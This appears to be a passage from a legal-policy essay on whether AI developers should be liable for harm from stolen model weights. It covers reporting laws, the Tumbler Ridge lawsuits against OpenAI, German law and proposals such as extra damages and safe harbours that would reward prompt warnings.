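Some federal and state laws require owners to report stolen explosives or guns to the authorities, but don't require them to warn their neighbours. Under federal law, anyone who discovers a theft of explosives from their stock must tell the government and local police within 24 hours, and gun dealers must report stolen guns within 48 hours. Some states also require private gun owners to report thefts, and California gives them five days.

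Such laws can still help victims sue, because courts often treat breaking a safety law as evidence of negligence, or even as negligence in itself. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver broke a local traffic rule by leaving a truck unlocked with the key in it, and a thief took the truck and ran someone over. The court held the truck's owner responsible. On day 0, the hospital would have no broken state AI law to cite. If a federal law required developers to report stolen weights, the hospital could cite a breach of that law, though the developer could argue that Congress meant it to inform officials, not to protect hospitals.

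### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The closest current lawsuits accuse OpenAI of failing to report dangerous users. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Its staff discussed calling the police, but the company decided not to.

Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the number of claims against OpenAI and its chief executive at 37. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss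 in September.

In a motion that became public with most redactions removed on 7 December, OpenAI denied having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" whose patient threatens an identifiable person (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Reports from early December mention no ruling on the motions.

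OpenAI makes a similar argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's position that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The case is in a Florida federal court, so the judge may have to consider *Stevens*.

These suits differ from a weight theft in some ways that help the developer and others that help the victims. OpenAI had a continuing relationship with Van Rootselaar, knew what she had written and could have given the police her account details, while a robbed developer may not know who the thief is. But OpenAI also had to consider a user's privacy, and a thief has no comparable claim to it. The shooter also used guns, whereas the stolen model would itself be the weapon. If OpenAI wins because it had no special relationship with its users,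 a robbed developer would still have to answer the argument that it created the danger. If the families win because of such a relationship, their victory might not help a hospital attacked by someone with no relationship to the developer.

### If the FBI asked for silence

The FBI's request on day 0 would be useful evidence that the developer behaved reasonably, but it probably wouldn't end the case. A court order forbidding disclosure would be a much better defence. Without one, a jury might accept a week's silence to protect an arrest but not three months, especially if the developer could have sent browser makers details of flaws without mentioning the theft.

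A developer that the authorities ask to stay silent should get the request in writing. OpenAI cited the continuing police investigation as one reason to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats sealed. Judge Jacqueline Corley noted that neither the Canadian police nor any provincial agency had asked for secrecy, and she ordered most of the material released.

A hospital would find it even harder to sue the government. In *Davidson*, the court protected police who kept quiet while watching a suspect, and federal law generally bars negligence claims over officials' policy judgements. The government could also claim the evidence was a state secret. If officials chose silence and the developer reasonably went along with them, the hospital might have nobody to sue. This is another reason for a fixed limit on official silence.

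### A hospital in Munich

A German hospital could probably sue under German law, because EU rules generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. German courts have long held that whoever creates or maintains a source of danger must take reasonable precautions to protect others, which can include warning them. This duty resembles the one in section 39 but is much better established. Germany's road traffic law also makes a vehicle's keeper liable for a thief's accident if the keeper's fault made the theft possible.

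Purely financial losses are hard to recover in Germany too, and German courts don't award American-style punitive damages. The hospital would also have less power to demand the developer's internal documents, which might be the only proof of when the developer knew about the theft. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, but a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it never put the product on the market, as with an unreleased model. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that legal scholars have neglected AI harms that cross borders.

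### Proposals to change the law

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer that Ramakrishnan wrote with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, warns that developers could face substantial liability if they neglect the industry's leading safety practices. It also finds considerable uncertainty about liability for misuse by third parties, which states may treat very differently.

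In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability should be the main way of governing AI because it directly addresses the core problem, that developers impose risks on other people. He would treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for the harm even if they had been careful. He would also allow punitive damages when a smaller accident showed that the developer had risked a disaster too large for it to pay for. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* also argues for strict liability.

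Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, mainly because strict liability could discourage developers from releasing models that help many people. That objection is less persuasive for stolen weights, since the public gains nothing from a badly guarded copy. He also points out that neither rule does much to deter a harm so large that it would bankrupt the developer. In 2024 he wrote a newspaper article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", but he now thinks dangerous abilities are arriving too fast for that approach. He wants developers to have a legal duty to investigate their risks, and outsiders to check that they do.

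Congress has focused on other harms. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers under product liability principles, but those might not cover a model that was stolen rather than sold. A new California law stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, but a developer whose model was stolen could still blame the thief.

### Rewarding the developer that warns

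Liability could discourage developers from giving the warnings it is meant to encourage. Suppose a developer with poor security would be liable for all the harm, H, from a stolen model if victims traced the model to it. If it stays silent, victims trace the model with probability q, so it expects to pay qH. If it warns people, it prevents a share b of the harm but identifies itself, so it pays (1 − b)H. Silence costs the developer less whenever q is less than 1 − b. For example, if q and b are both 20 per cent, it expects to pay 0.2H if it stays silent and 0.8H if it warns people.

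Liability can also make a developer less willing to look for thefts. Ramakrishnan thinks the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating risks, because what they find may become evidence against them. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer has harmed someone and failed to disclose the incident or take reasonable steps to discover it. A developer would then benefit less from keeping logs too poor to reveal a theft.

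A safe harbour would instead shield companies from liability if they met set conditions. A discussion panel summarised in RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed safe harbours among six tools for governing AI. Ohio already gives companies a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if they follow a recognised security standard. Once its rule takes effect, CIRCIA will keep companies' reports to CISA out of court, but it won't protect companies from lawsuits over the incident itself.

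Extra damages for silence and a safe harbour for developers that warn people work better together. In the example, extra damages alone would have to more than quadruple a silent developer's bill before warning became cheaper. If a safe harbour halved the damages for a developer that warned people, that developer's bill would fall to 0.4H, and the silent developer's bill would only have to more than double.

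Halving damages would leave victims to bear the rest of their losses, which is hard to justify when the developer was careless. Congress could require developers to pay into a shared compensation fund, as nuclear plant operators must after a large accident. A more modest safe harbour would leave ordinary damages unchanged, rule out punitive damages and bar the use of the warning as evidence of carelessness.

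Politicians may be suspicious of any protection for AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that developers should be liable for what they build, and complained that they were asking for liability shields instead (Uren, 2026, *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*). A safe harbour for warnings would be much narrower than the shields he objected to, if its conditions were strict. The developer would have to tell the government within a day, warn the most useful defenders within the two-week limit and preserve its logs for an independent investigator. It would lose the protection if it misled anyone about the theft, or if it was still silent on day 15 without a written extension from the government.
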